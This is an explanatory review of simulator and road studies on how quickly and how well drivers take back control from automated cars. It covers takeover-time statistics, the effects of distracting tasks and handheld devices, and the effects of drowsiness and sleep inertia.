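
A handheld device, by contrast, probably affects the driver's ability to take over. A driver has to put the phone down and move both arms before steering, however urgent the situation. Zhang and colleagues cite a related experiment in which moving the arms from the task to the controls took longer than noticing and understanding the takeover request. They recommend against using handheld devices when an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted display as a safer alternative.

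A measured takeover time is limited evidence of how much warning drivers need. Suppose a manufacturer gives drivers seven seconds' warning, finds that they respond after three seconds on average, and concludes that four seconds would be enough. With four seconds, drivers would probably respond sooner, so the test doesn't show how many would fail to respond in time. They would also skip some of the checks they had made when they had more time. The average takeover time would look better even though the takeovers had become more dangerous.

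For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues argue that a low mean takeover time should not necessarily be a design goal. They would prefer cars with sensors that detect problems further ahead, or cars that warn each other, to give drivers more time.

### The slowest drivers

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) treats 2.72 seconds as the minimum time a driver needs to regain control safely. But that figure is an average, and many drivers take longer, so it cannot be a safe minimum. It also covers only the time until the driver's first input, after which the car still has to slow down or change lanes.

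Takeover times are also right-skewed, with a long tail on the slow side. Nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second, but there is no similar limit on how slow a driver can be. Statisticians often describe such data with a log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell shape.

Suppose a group of drivers has takeover times that follow a log-normal distribution, with a mean of 3.65 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.33 seconds.

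| Share of drivers | Takeover time |
|---|---|
| Slowest 50 percent | more than 3.4 s |
| Slowest 10 percent | more than 5.4 s |
| Slowest 5 percent | more than 6.1 s |
| Slowest 1 percent | more than 7.8 s |
| Slowest 0.1 percent | more than 10.2 s |

With a seven-second budget, about 2 percent of these drivers would reach the obstacle before touching the controls. Another 12 percent would respond with less than two seconds left and, at 120 km/h, would have to brake at more than 8.3 m/s² to stop in time, which is close to the limit for tyres on a dry road. A driver with the mean takeover time, by contrast, would have more than three seconds left.

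In reality, some of the slow drivers would probably respond faster when they saw the obstacle coming. But the curve can also underestimate how often drivers are extremely slow. It implies that a driver would take at least 5.6 times the median about once in two million takeovers. Eriksson and Stanton recorded one such case, the 25.75-second response, among roughly 300 takeovers by drivers who were watching the automation. Their drivers were under no pressure, so such a slow response may not happen in an emergency. Still, it suggests that the slowest responses have separate causes, such as a missed message, that a smooth curve fitted to typical drivers does not capture.

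The spread also grows with the mean. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation across the 397 conditions for which both were available. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line.) Anything that slows the average driver therefore tends to delay the slowest drivers even more. If the standard deviation stayed in the same proportion to the mean as in the example above, the slowest 1 percent would take more than 4.3 seconds when the mean is two seconds, and more than 10.7 seconds when the mean is five. A fixed safety margin of three seconds above the mean would cover the other 99 percent of drivers in the first case but fall 2.7 seconds short in the second.

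A driver who never responds has no takeover time to record, and Zhang and colleagues note that the published means leave such drivers out. Suppose 18 of 20 drivers respond after an average of three seconds and two hit the obstacle without reacting. The published mean is three seconds, the same as if all 20 had responded in that average time. The mean from the BMW experiment with the pedestrian and the trailer also covers only the drivers who intervened.

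Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or set a safe time budget. Crashes may depend on extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and experiments with a few dozen people will seldom include them. Zhang's team asks researchers to publish every individual takeover time so that others can study the slowest ones.

### Where other meta-analyses agree, and what they add on quality

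Occupied hands still delay a takeover when Level 2 experiments are left out. *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance* (Shi and Bengler, 2022) includes only Level 3 experiments and reports its results as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| Active task instead of monitoring | 0.66 |
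| Task that the driver must put away | 0.63 |
| Visual instead of non-visual task | 0.33 |

As a rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. So having to put something away has about twice the effect of having to look at it. This matches the order that Zhang and colleagues found, although the two meta-analyses are not fully independent because they share some experiments. Shi and Bengler add that experiments in which drivers only monitor the automation will underestimate takeover times in Level 3 cars, since most people want such a car so that they can do something else.

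The Athens meta-analysis by Sekadakis and Yannis also found that takeover requests shorten takeover times and longer time budgets lengthen them, but the estimated sizes of these effects differ widely between analyses. Sekadakis and Yannis estimate that each additional second of time budget adds 1.8 percent to the takeover time, or about 0.05 seconds for a takeover of 2.7 seconds. Gold's equation gives 0.33 seconds. Sekadakis and Yannis also associate urgent requests with longer takeover times, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Comparisons between experiments can produce such contradictions when urgent situations also differ in other ways, so within-study comparisons are more trustworthy on the effect of urgency.

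Zhang's and Shi's teams examined only how long takeovers take. Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, also examined how well drivers take over, using 51 experiments on Level 3 automation. They found that non-driving tasks make takeovers worse, especially tasks that make the same demands as driving, such as looking. Giving drivers additional information during the takeover made no measurable difference.

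Weaver and DeLucia found only weak evidence that shorter time budgets harm takeovers, and the BMW experiments also had trouble confirming this effect. One reason may be that experimenters usually compare budgets only a few seconds apart, and drivers spend part of any extra time deciding what to do. That would leave little extra time for the manoeuvre itself, so any improvement would be small and hard to detect with a few dozen drivers. Weaver and DeLucia still recommend giving drivers more time.

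According to Sekadakis and Yannis, shorter takeover times go together with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane keeping and somewhat more crashes. An obstacle close ahead forces drivers to both respond quickly and manoeuvre hard, so this link doesn't mean that responding quickly causes crashes.

A 2021 meta-analysis by Soares and colleagues found very different crash rates at similar takeover times. It sorted 150 mean takeover times from simulator experiments into four groups with similar set-ups. In two of the groups, drivers took about 2.6 seconds on average, but the mean crash rate was 15.4 percent in one and 1.7 percent in the other. Experiments in the group with more crashes more often required drivers to do a non-driving task. The crash comparison is based on only 18 conditions because few experiments reported crashes.

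## Reading, typing and talking: how non-driving tasks affect the takeover

The crash rates that Soares and colleagues compared suggest that a non-driving task may do harm that cannot be seen in takeover time. Researchers at the car maker Daimler examined this in a series of simulator experiments.

Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, proposed that drivers get physically ready and work out what to do at the same time. If getting ready is mostly a reflex, a task that absorbs the driver's attention should hardly slow it but should delay or worsen the decision.

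### Fast to the wheel, worse at steering

In *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), Zeeb and colleagues tested this idea with tasks people might really do in a Level 3 car. They asked 96 people what they would do while their car drove itself, and chose the three most popular activities that take the eyes off the road: writing an email, reading the news and watching a video.

The experiment had 79 participants with a mean age of about 40, who spent half an hour in a moving-base simulator. Eleven of them had no task. The other 68 replied to a meeting invitation, read a long business article or watched a science programme, all on a 15-inch touchscreen fixed to the centre console, so they didn't have to hold anything.

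Each participant went through four takeovers. The most revealing one came in a bend with faded lane markings. The car, travelling at 120 km/h, prompted the driver to take over and switched its automation off four seconds later unless the driver intervened sooner. A gust from the right then pushed the car left for ten seconds, so the driver had to steer to stay in the lane.

Drivers put their hands on the wheel about as quickly with a task as without one. But over the next ten seconds, those without a task were on average 20 cm from the centre of the lane, compared with 28 cm for those who had been reading the news and 29 cm for those who had been watching a video. Those who had been reading also had slightly higher sideways acceleration. Drivers who had been writing an email did not differ significantly from those without a task.

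We would expect this if drivers can put their hands back on the wheel before they understand the situation. A driver who looks up from a video can grip the wheel at once, but still has to notice the bend, the missing markings and the wind. The first steering corrections then come late or are too large or too small, and the car wanders. Researchers who measured only the time until drivers touched the wheel would have concluded that the tasks did no harm.

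However, an extra 8 or 9 cm matters little by itself, because a car 1.9 m wide in a 3.75 m lane has more than 90 cm to spare on each side. Nobody crashed. The groups were small, and the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, so the similar hand movements don't rule out a delay caused by the tasks.

The time at which drivers intervened is harder to interpret. More than a third of them let the four seconds run out, including nine of the 16 who were watching a video. Among those who intervened in time, the video watchers took 3.02 seconds and the drivers without a task took 1.86 seconds. This large gap rests on only about seven people in each group. Zeeb and colleagues suspect that the lack of urgency hid part of the tasks' effect, because even an attentive driver had no reason to act at once.

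In the last takeover, drivers without a task had a different advantage, because some of them anticipated the need to take over. The lane was about to end at roadworks, and the car slowed to 80 km/h about a kilometre before it issued the request. Four of the 11 drivers without a task took over before the request, whereas none of the news readers did. On average, drivers without a task took over 414 m before the end of the lane, compared with 154 m for the news readers. The four early drivers probably account for most of that difference, but takeover times measured from the request can't capture their anticipation.

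### Separating eyes, hands and mind

A task can occupy the driver's eyes, hands or mind. Typing a message on a phone occupies all three, so an experiment with that task alone can't show which one impairs the takeover. In a later experiment, *Why is steering not the same as braking?*, Zeeb and colleagues tried to separate the effects.

Of the 95 drivers, 16 had no task, 39 read from a tablet mounted in the car and 40 read from a tablet they held. Before one takeover, the readers just had to read a text. Before another, they had to search a text for spelling mistakes and call out any they found. They rated this second task as mentally harder.

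Both takeovers were urgent. In one, a gust of wind pushed the car sideways and the driver had to steer. In the other, a vehicle cut in ahead and slowed down, and the driver had to brake. The differences between the group means show roughly how much each kind of interference impairs the takeover. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | Main difference | First steering | Greatest distance from lane centre | First braking |
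|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mounted tablet instead of no task | Eyes and mind | +0.27 s* | +0.14 m | +0.08 s |
| Handheld instead of mounted tablet | Hands | +0.55 s* | +0.40 m* | +0.22 s |
| Finding mistakes instead of reading | Mind | +0.27 s | +0.22 m | −0.08 s |

Holding the tablet impaired the takeover most. In all three comparisons, braking was delayed less than steering. One likely reason is that drivers can brake without using their hands. Zeeb and colleagues also suggest that a car cutting in is an obvious danger and braking is a well-practised response to it, while a gust of wind is harder to interpret. Since the steering test always involved wind and the braking test always involved another vehicle, the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

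The results also weaken the idea that reaching for the wheel is a pure reflex. In the steering takeover, drivers without a task touched the wheel after 1.17 seconds, while those with a mounted tablet took 1.48 seconds. This difference was not quite significant, but when Zeeb and colleagues combined the mounted and handheld groups, even ordinary reading clearly delayed drivers in touching the wheel. They suggest that the delay appears only when the situation is urgent.

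### Eyes off the road

Looking away from the road is probably more dangerous when the driver has to find a way through traffic. Radlmayr, Gold and colleagues compared a visual task with a memory task in *How Traffic Situations and Non-Driving Related Tasks Affect the Take-Over Quality* (2014). The experiment, the third in Gold's series, divided 48 BMW employees into three groups of 16.

One group used the automation while doing the visual search task from the 2013 experiment. Another used it while doing a "two-back" memory task, in which they compared each item in a series with the one two places earlier. The two-back task left their eyes free to watch the road. The remaining group did the same memory task while driving manually.

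Every driver encountered four crash sites, each with a time budget of seven seconds. At three of them, the neighbouring lanes were empty. At the other, the crashed cars blocked the middle lane and traffic filled the lanes on both sides, so at first drivers could only brake.

With traffic on both sides, eight of the 16 drivers doing the visual task crashed, compared with three or four in each of the other groups. Yet mean takeover times in this situation were similar for the visual and memory tasks, at 2.7 to 2.9 seconds, and neither braking nor time to collision differed significantly between the two. The crash figures suggest that seeing the traffic beforehand helps when there is no easy escape route, but they come from small groups and a single situation.

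Some cars use cameras to check whether the driver is looking at the road. Given the similar takeover times, Radlmayr and colleagues also warn that a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else may be no quicker to take over than one who was looking at a screen.

Drivers doing a visual task can still keep some track of the road by glancing up. In a 2015 experiment, Zeeb and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 89 drivers doing a visual task in an automated car. They classed the drivers as low, medium or high risk by how they divided their glances between the task and the road. The vehicle in front then changed lanes and revealed a broken-down car, while a line of vehicles blocked the lane to the left. The automated car began to brake, but would have hit the broken-down car within 4.9 to 6.6 seconds if the driver had done nothing.

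The high-risk drivers reacted later, and their reactions were more often inappropriate, although they were physically ready as soon as the others. Regular glances may have given the low-risk drivers a rough picture of the traffic that they only had to update. But the drivers chose how often to look up, so it is also possible that careful people both glance more and respond better. The experiment doesn't show that telling a driver to look up more often would help.

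### Hands occupied

Zeeb and colleagues used their video recordings of the takeover with the gust of wind to see what drivers did with anything they were holding.

| What the driver did with the tablet | Share of drivers | First look at the road | First steering | Greatest distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put it away, then took over | 31% | 2.04 s | 3.43 s | 1.83 m |
| Put it away while taking over | 59% | 0.92 s | 2.54 s | 1.16 m |
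| Took over, then put it away | 10% | 1.22 s | 2.38 s | 1.21 m |

The drivers who put the tablet away first were much slower with their hands. They also looked at the road more than a second later than those who did both at once, presumably because they were looking for somewhere to put the tablet. This explains why holding the tablet delayed the average first look at the road, which surprised the researchers. An average for handheld devices therefore combines two quite different groups of drivers. Most lost little time, but nearly a third lost a lot and strayed far from the centre of the lane.

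Handheld devices also caused some of the longest delays in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. Wandtner, who studied the effect of different kinds of task in a doctoral thesis at the University of Würzburg, singled out as a problem those that occupy both the eyes and the hands and involve a lot of movement.

Some drivers also go back to the task after the request. In *How Will Drivers Take Back Control in Automated Vehicles?* (Nagaraju, Ansah and colleagues, 2021), 19 students played a guessing game by typing on a laptop while a simulated car drove itself. They got an early warning about a narrow road and merging traffic ahead, then an emergency warning if they had not yet taken over. The whole process could take up to 15 seconds in one condition and 30 in the other.

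The students often switched back and forth between the game and the road before taking over, and were more likely to do so when they had more time. A second added to the warning therefore doesn't give the driver a full extra second to study the traffic. However, six of the students had no driving licence, the road was empty, and the students took control by pressing a space bar. The experiment shows that people may behave this way, but not how often experienced drivers would do so on a motorway.

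### Mind occupied

The evidence on mental load is less consistent. A phone call leaves the eyes free, and it seems to have a small effect on takeover time compared with traffic. Körber and colleagues (2016) examined both in the drives that served as experiments 4 and 6 in Gold's series. They compared 36 younger and 36 older drivers, half of whom played a hands-free guessing game meant to resemble a phone conversation. The review by Liang and colleagues lists the mean takeover times.

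| Drivers | Empty road | 10 vehicles per km | 20 vehicles per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no conversation | 2.58 s | 3.32 s | 3.52 s |
| Younger, conversation | 2.76 s | 3.70 s | 3.66 s |
| Older, no conversation | 2.41 s | 3.41 s | 3.41 s |
| Older, conversation | 2.62 s | 3.25 s | 3.56 s |

The conversation added only 0.15 seconds on average across both age groups and all three traffic densities, while going from an empty road to 20 vehicles per kilometre added about 0.95 seconds. Each row covers roughly 18 drivers, and individual times typically varied by about a second, so a difference of 0.15 seconds could easily be due to chance.

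The statistics on takeover performance leave out one serious failure. A 79-year-old driver who was playing the game missed the takeover request and had not reacted after five seconds, when the experimenter stepped in. The experimenter had been answering a question from the driver when the tone sounded. The driver may have had poor hearing, but a voice can also mask a short tone.

In Radlmayr and colleagues' experiment, drivers with the memory task took as long to take over as those with the visual task. The delay may have come from the automation rather than mental load, since the manual drivers were quicker despite the memory task. The experiment had no group that used the automation without any task, so it can't separate the two effects.

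The comparison between reading and finding spelling mistakes is cleaner, because both groups looked at the same kind of screen. Drivers who had been looking for mistakes steered a little later and less accurately on average, but neither difference was significant. In the braking takeover, there was practically no difference between the groups. The drivers looking for mistakes seemed to brake more often, even when the situation called only for steering. Zeeb and colleagues suggest that these drivers braked to gain time, as Gold and colleagues suspected of the drivers in the 2013 experiment. If so, mental load may affect how drivers respond more than how soon they respond.

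That would explain some of the disagreement between experiments. A demanding task may worsen drivers' steering or choice of lane without delaying their first press on the brake, so an experiment's result can depend on which of these the researcher measures. In an experiment by Merat and colleagues, which Zeeb and colleagues describe, drivers playing a quiz responded as soon as other drivers but adjusted their speed less effectively.

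The available evidence suggests that ordinary conversation adds little to the average takeover time, and much less than traffic does. A more absorbing task may impair steering and decisions, but the experiments were too small to show by how much.

### Can a task keep the driver alert?

Some researchers think that the right task could help drivers take over. Neubauer and colleagues found in a simulator that using a mobile phone slowed drivers' emergency braking when they drove manually, but that phone users braked sooner than other drivers after automated driving. They suggest that supervising an automated car demands so little that people lose alertness, and that a phone call counteracts this. Schömig and colleagues measured how far drivers' eyelids drooped during automated driving and found that those playing a quiz were less drowsy.

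The 2016 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues showed no such benefit. Drivers without a task steered best and were the most likely to anticipate the roadworks. But the longest automated stretch lasted less than 12 minutes, and the drivers had several takeovers in half an hour, so they had little opportunity to become bored or sleepy. A stimulating task would be most useful to drivers in that state, and the experiments on fatigue are a better test of whether it helps them.

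The kind of activity may matter as well. Watching a video impaired steering, while writing an email had no measurable effect, even though drivers rated the email as more distracting. Zeeb and colleagues suggest that people become passive when watching a video, but stay active when writing an email and pause between sentences. They acknowledge that, by this explanation, the drivers with nothing to do should have been the least alert, yet those drivers performed best.

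An experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019) suggests that watching a video slows the takeover no more than a phone conversation does. They tested seven combinations of visual, audible and vibrating takeover requests. People watching a video had shorter mean takeover times than people in a phone conversation with all seven combinations, by about 0.2 seconds on average, according to the figures that Liang and colleagues list. This need not conflict with Zeeb and colleagues' experiment, in which the clearest effect of the video was on steering, because Yoon and colleagues' figures are takeover times.

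It is therefore too early to recommend tasks as a way to keep drivers alert. Drivers must be awake to take over safely, but an awake driver who is absorbed in something else still has to work out what the traffic is doing.

### How well drivers judge themselves

Drivers in the 2016 experiment were not good judges of when a task was too absorbing, so car makers may not be able to rely on drivers to put such a task aside. On a scale from 0 to 20, the drivers rated the email more distracting than the video, with means of 15.8 and 10.1. But when Zeeb and colleagues grouped the drivers by how distracting they had found their own task, those who had felt very distracted took over no later and steered no worse than those who had hardly felt distracted.

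Drivers' ratings of the takeover itself are more informative, though they also need careful interpretation. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, asked 57 drivers in Delft to rate each of nine takeovers. The drivers had to remember the position of a blue box, in a task with three levels of difficulty, while traffic was set at 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre. They had seven seconds to take over and pass a collision ahead.

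Liang's team wanted to distinguish between two things that a task might reduce, situation awareness and spare capacity. They define spare capacity as the driver's ability to handle the takeover minus the demands of the takeover. A driver may know exactly where the surrounding cars are and still find it hard to deal with them in time. The team estimated both situation awareness and spare capacity from questionnaires and eye movements.

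They then trained a computer model to predict each aspect of the takeover from the driver's age, experience, driving style and similar characteristics. They added the measures of situation awareness or spare capacity and checked how much the typical prediction error fell. The more it fell, the more useful that measure was for predicting the takeover.

| Aspect of the takeover | Error reduction with situation awareness | Error reduction with spare capacity |
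|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 9.7% | Not significant |
| Takeover time | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Largest steering angle | Not significant | 10.0% |
| Hardest braking | Not significant | 13.1% |
| Driver's rating of the risk | 13.0% | 25.9% |
| Driver's satisfaction with the takeover | 16.3% | 37.1% |

Situation awareness was more useful for predicting how soon drivers looked up, while spare capacity was more useful for predicting how abruptly they steered and braked. This fits the Daimler experiments, in which quick first movements did not guarantee good steering. But neither measure helped predict the minimum time to collision, so spare capacity doesn't explain all of takeover quality. The predictions were also rough, with a typical error of 1.15 seconds for takeover time even when spare capacity was included.

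Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because the drivers filled in the questionnaire after each takeover. Someone who had just braked hard to avoid a crash may have rated the situation as demanding because of that. Ratings of risk and satisfaction came from the same questionnaire, so a driver who felt confident would probably have given favourable answers throughout. The link between spare capacity and satisfaction therefore probably looks stronger than it is.

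Liang and colleagues found that the most satisfied drivers tended to be confident, comfortable with risk and brief in their mirror checks. Satisfaction is thus a poor guide to safety, because a driver who barely looked in the mirror may not know that another car had to brake. Whether drivers thought they had enough time depended mainly on personal traits such as gender, age and patience, and adding situation awareness or spare capacity did not significantly improve the prediction. Asking customers whether the warning was long enough would therefore be a poor way for a manufacturer to evaluate it.

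### Which tasks could a car maker allow?

The Daimler experiments support Zhang and colleagues' advice against handheld devices. Mounting the tablet in the car removed most of the harm caused by holding it, but reading was still less safe than watching the road.

Another possible advantage of a built-in screen is that the car can interrupt whatever is on it. Radlmayr and colleagues switched off their tasks when the takeover request came, and Zeeb and colleagues showed a warning on the screen that drivers were using. A car can't interrupt a paperback, or a phone it isn't connected to. Switching the task off seems sensible given how readily Nagaraju and colleagues' students returned to their game, but these experiments did not compare takeovers with and without switching it off.

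Hands-free conversation looks acceptable when judged by average takeover time. But one driver missed the tone, so the car should also use a signal that a voice can't mask, such as a vibrating seat, and should mute any call playing through its speakers. The car can't mute a passenger, so a driver talking to one would still have to rely on the vibration or on the passenger hearing the tone.

The risk of reading or watching videos on a fixed screen is harder to judge because it depends on the situation in which the driver has to take over. In the 2016 experiment, all the drivers managed to hold their lane in a gust of wind. In Radlmayr and colleagues' experiment, half of the drivers doing a visual task crashed when traffic blocked the lanes on both sides. Drivers can't know in advance whether a takeover will be an emergency, so a car maker that allows these tasks has to make sure that emergency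 takeovers are rare or that the car can brake for the obstacle itself.

More notice of a takeover would help drivers when the car can give it. Wandtner found that drivers avoided starting a task shortly before a takeover they could predict. A display showing how many minutes of automated driving remain would let them finish an email before the motorway ends, but it would not help when a crashed car appears around a bend.

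These experiments leave out many of the things people want to do in automated cars. Besides email, news and videos, the 96 people in Zeeb and colleagues' survey often mentioned eating, drinking, relaxing and working on a laptop. A driver with a laptop on their knees and a cup of coffee in one hand has to put both down before steering, and may spill the coffee.

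## Tired and sleeping drivers: the fatigue experiments

A driver with nothing to do while the car drives itself may become drowsy or fall asleep. A loud tone will usually wake them, but they may not be fit to drive straight away.

### Monotony, fatigue, sleepiness and sleep

Weinbeer, Baur and colleagues point out in *Highly automated driving* that researchers don't agree on how to define fatigue, sleepiness and drowsiness. Rough definitions are enough to compare the experiments. Monotony is a feature of the situation, as on an hour's drive along an empty motorway. Fatigue is a person's need for rest, which monotony can produce even in someone who has slept well. Sleepiness is the tendency to fall asleep, which increases with lack of sleep and late at night. Drowsiness is the transition from being awake to sleeping.

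Experimenters produce fatigue by giving people a long, uneventful drive or a dull task. They produce sleepiness by limiting people to four or five hours of sleep the night before, testing them in the evening and forbidding coffee.

Trained observers or cameras can measure how long a driver's eyelids stay closed. Drivers can also rate themselves, for instance on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy and struggling to stay awake). But answering a question may rouse them.

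Electrodes on the scalp give the clearest evidence of whether someone is asleep, and how deeply. An expert classifies each 30 seconds of the recording as waking or as one of four stages of sleep: N1 (the lightest), N2 (about half of a night's sleep), N3 (deep sleep) and REM (which brings vivid dreams).

### Woken to drive

Sleep inertia is the groggy period after waking, when people think slowly and perform worse. It can last up to 30 minutes. In *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021) measured its effect on takeovers in a realistic simulator. They tested 31 drivers when alert and after waking them from stable sleep, which they confirmed with brain recordings. The drivers had 15 seconds to take over after waking.

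Drivers made more errors when they took over after sleeping. Their lane keeping was much worse for the first three minutes, or five kilometres at 100 km/h, and then recovered quickly. They also drove more slowly, and their speed was less steady for at least ten minutes, which was as long as the researchers measured.

Drivers probably made these errors because they needed more time to wake up properly, rather than to reach the controls. Slow reactions alone don't explain the errors, because the delay after sleep fits easily into 15 seconds. *Resync* (2021), a paper on waking people in automated vehicles, reports that it was about three seconds in an earlier experiment by Wörle's team. That experiment suggested that 60 seconds is enough for a takeover after sleep, whereas drivers with 15 seconds drove significantly worse.

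Sleepy drivers who stay awake also drive badly, so comparing woken drivers only with alert ones makes a nap look worse than it is. In *Differential effects of driver sleepiness and sleep inertia on driving behavior*, Wörle, Metz and colleagues compared alert, sleepy and newly woken drivers over ten minutes of manual driving. Both the sleepy and the woken drivers had trouble holding their lane and speed. But the woken drivers' lane keeping soon recovered, and they slowed down to compensate for their condition, while the sleepy drivers did neither. A nap may therefore help a driver in the long run, if the car does not hand over control in the first few minutes after it.

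### How deeply the driver slept

In *Strategic naps in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues tested whether a short nap could avoid sleep inertia. Their 24 participants had slept for only about four hours the night before. While the simulated car drove itself, the driver's seat reclined to 45 degrees and they had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep. The seat then moved upright, and a voice told them that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. On another drive, they listened to a podcast to stay awake.

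Nap length made little difference. Sleep depth mattered more, especially the stage the driver was in just before the request. Drivers made more errors after waking from N2 or N3 than when they had already been awake, but their takeover times did not rise significantly. Takeover time increased most clearly after N1, the lightest stage, but only ten awakenings were from N1, so that result could be due to chance.

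The mean takeover time across all the drives was 16.4 seconds, far longer than in most other experiments. Timing stopped when the driver pressed a button on the steering wheel, and the total probably includes some waiting for the seat to move upright. The road was also straight and empty, so the drivers had little reason to hurry.

Recordings from the same drives may explain how someone can respond in time and still drive badly. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, measured delta waves, the slow brain waves typical of deep sleep. During the takeover, these waves were nearly twice as strong in drivers who had just woken from N2 or N3 as in drivers who had been awake. They were still about a third stronger in the first 30 seconds of manual driving. Yet the woken drivers' hearts beat 9.5 times a minute faster than the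 other drivers' hearts.

The drivers' bodies were thus under stress while their brains still showed traces of sleep. In the next 30 seconds, neither difference was statistically significant. But the drivers in Wörle and colleagues' experiment kept their lane poorly for three minutes, so a normal brain recording may not mean that a driver has fully recovered.

### How long to wait after waking

Drivers must stay awake at Level 3, but a manufacturer could let them sleep at Level 4, where the car can stop safely if the driver doesn't wake up. The sleep experiments are therefore relevant to designing Level 4 cars, and to Level 3 drivers who fall asleep anyway.

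Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025), in *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode*, let nine people take back control in their own time. In 33 simulator drives, they switched off the automation an average of 1.5 minutes after the alarm, and at most about 3.5 minutes after it. As in Eriksson and Stanton's study, the drivers had no deadline, so they may have taken longer than they needed. They may also have taken over too soon, if they felt ready before they were.

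Aviation guidelines advise pilots to wait much longer, 15 to 20 minutes after a nap, before returning to duty, according to Tomzig and colleagues. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking. Sleep inertia was the main cause of the incident that followed, which injured seven passengers.

*The Potential of Napping in Automated Driving and User Preferences* (2026) reports an online survey of 280 people, about 42 percent of whom said they would sleep in an automated car if they could. The median respondent expected to be fit to drive five minutes after waking, which is sooner than the aviation guidelines assume. Five minutes is longer than the three minutes of poor lane keeping that Wörle and colleagues measured, but shorter than the ten minutes or more of unsteady speed.

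Speeding up the recovery is difficult. In an experiment described in the same paper, a reaction game made newly woken drivers more alert for a while but did not improve their wellbeing or motivation. In studies outside cars, bright or red light made people feel less sleepy but did not reliably improve their performance.

### Tired drivers who stay awake

Even well-rested people can tire quickly in an automated car. In *Asleep at the automated wheel*, Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2019) tested 60 drivers in a simulator in Braunschweig. Half had slept just under five hours on average and drove in the evening. The others had slept almost eight hours and drove during the day. In each half, 15 people used Level 3 automation and 15 drove manually. They had no phones and nothing to do but watch the road.

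Every five minutes, trained observers counted eyelid closures, yawns and other signs of tiredness. An earlier report on the experiment, UDV's *Tiredness and level 3* (2017), gives the time by which half of each group were moderately tired. (UDV is the accident research department of the German insurers' association.) Moderately tired drivers closed their eyes for half a second to a second at a time or stared without blinking.

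| Group | Time until half were moderately tired |
|---|---|
| Automated, short of sleep | About 20 minutes |
| Automated, well rested | About 35 minutes |
| Manual, short of sleep | About 40 minutes |
| Manual, well rested | Few signs of tiredness after an hour |

Well-rested drivers got tired slightly sooner with automation than sleep-deprived drivers did without it. Some drivers using automation closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep.

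The takeover request came when heavy rain began, and five seconds later the vehicle ahead braked from 120 to 80 km/h. Sleep-deprived drivers switched off the automation after 3.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.4 seconds for well-rested drivers after a long drive. Four or five people, about 30 percent of the sleep-deprived drivers, accounted for the difference. The long drive had made many of the well-rested drivers tired too, so the experiment did not compare tired drivers with alert ones.

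Tired drivers took much longer to get an overview of the situation. Ninety percent had looked at the road within one second and switched off the automation within six or seven. But 90 percent had checked the mirror and the speedometer only after 12 to 15 seconds, up to six seconds later than manual drivers.

Drivers who had used automation were also more likely to stay behind the braking vehicle instead of overtaking it. This was not necessarily a mistake, and UDV concluded that they handled the situation about as well as the manual drivers. But staying behind may mean that they didn't yet know whether the next lane was free.

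UDV recommends limiting Level 3 drives to 15 minutes if the driver has nothing else to do. It argues partly that tired drivers can't monitor the situation, but drivers have to do that at Level 2, not Level 3. The limit also has little relevance to drivers who read or watch a video. UDV itself suggests that a task controlled by the car might keep drivers awake.

Tiredness is a more immediate danger at Level 2, because nobody is watching the road if the driver nods off. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, people who had slept as usual were sleepier, reacted more slowly and fell asleep more often when they supervised a self-driving car than when they drove.

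*Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness* studied 89 drivers on a real motorway in Sweden. It compared manual driving with Level 2 driving, and daytime drives after a full night's sleep with night drives after sleep loss. The night drives made people markedly sleepier, while the automation had only a slight effect. Real traffic may keep drivers more alert than a simulator does. But leaving the driver with even less to do may add to the problem. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024), a test-track experiment with brain recordings, found that fatigue and mental underload were more pronounced at Level 3.

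### Why tired drivers can still react quickly

Weinbeer and colleagues found that drivers who were almost asleep reacted no more slowly than alert ones. The researchers took 31 Audi employees along the A9 motorway in a right-hand-drive Audi Q7. The participants sat on the left, with a dummy steering wheel and pedals, while an investigator behind a curtain drove the car. Relaxing music played, and two observers in the back seat rated the participants' drowsiness.

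When a participant reached a set level of drowsiness, the observers triggered a takeover request, and brake lights appeared on dashboard displays. The participant had to turn the dummy wheel to the left. The table shows the mean times for people who went through takeovers at all the levels listed, nine for the hands times and eight for the steering times.

| Driver's condition | Hands on the wheel | Wheel turned fully |
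|---|---|---|
| Not drowsy | 1.74 s | 2.09 s |
| Drowsy (eyes closed for 1–2 s at a time) | 1.49 s | 1.74 s |
| Extremely drowsy (eyes closed for 4 s or more) | 1.49 s | 1.72 s |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but with so few people the experiment could easily have missed an effect in either direction. The drivers had also practised more by the time they were drowsy. But a second group, whose first measured takeover came when they were already drowsy, was not significantly slower at that level.

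A more likely explanation is that the request startled them. Some drowsy drivers, but no alert ones, made a startled sound when it came. A startled person can turn a steering wheel quickly, and the experiment required nothing more. The drivers knew which way to steer, and nothing they did affected the real car, so the researchers could not tell whether a drowsy driver would have checked the mirror or kept the car under control.

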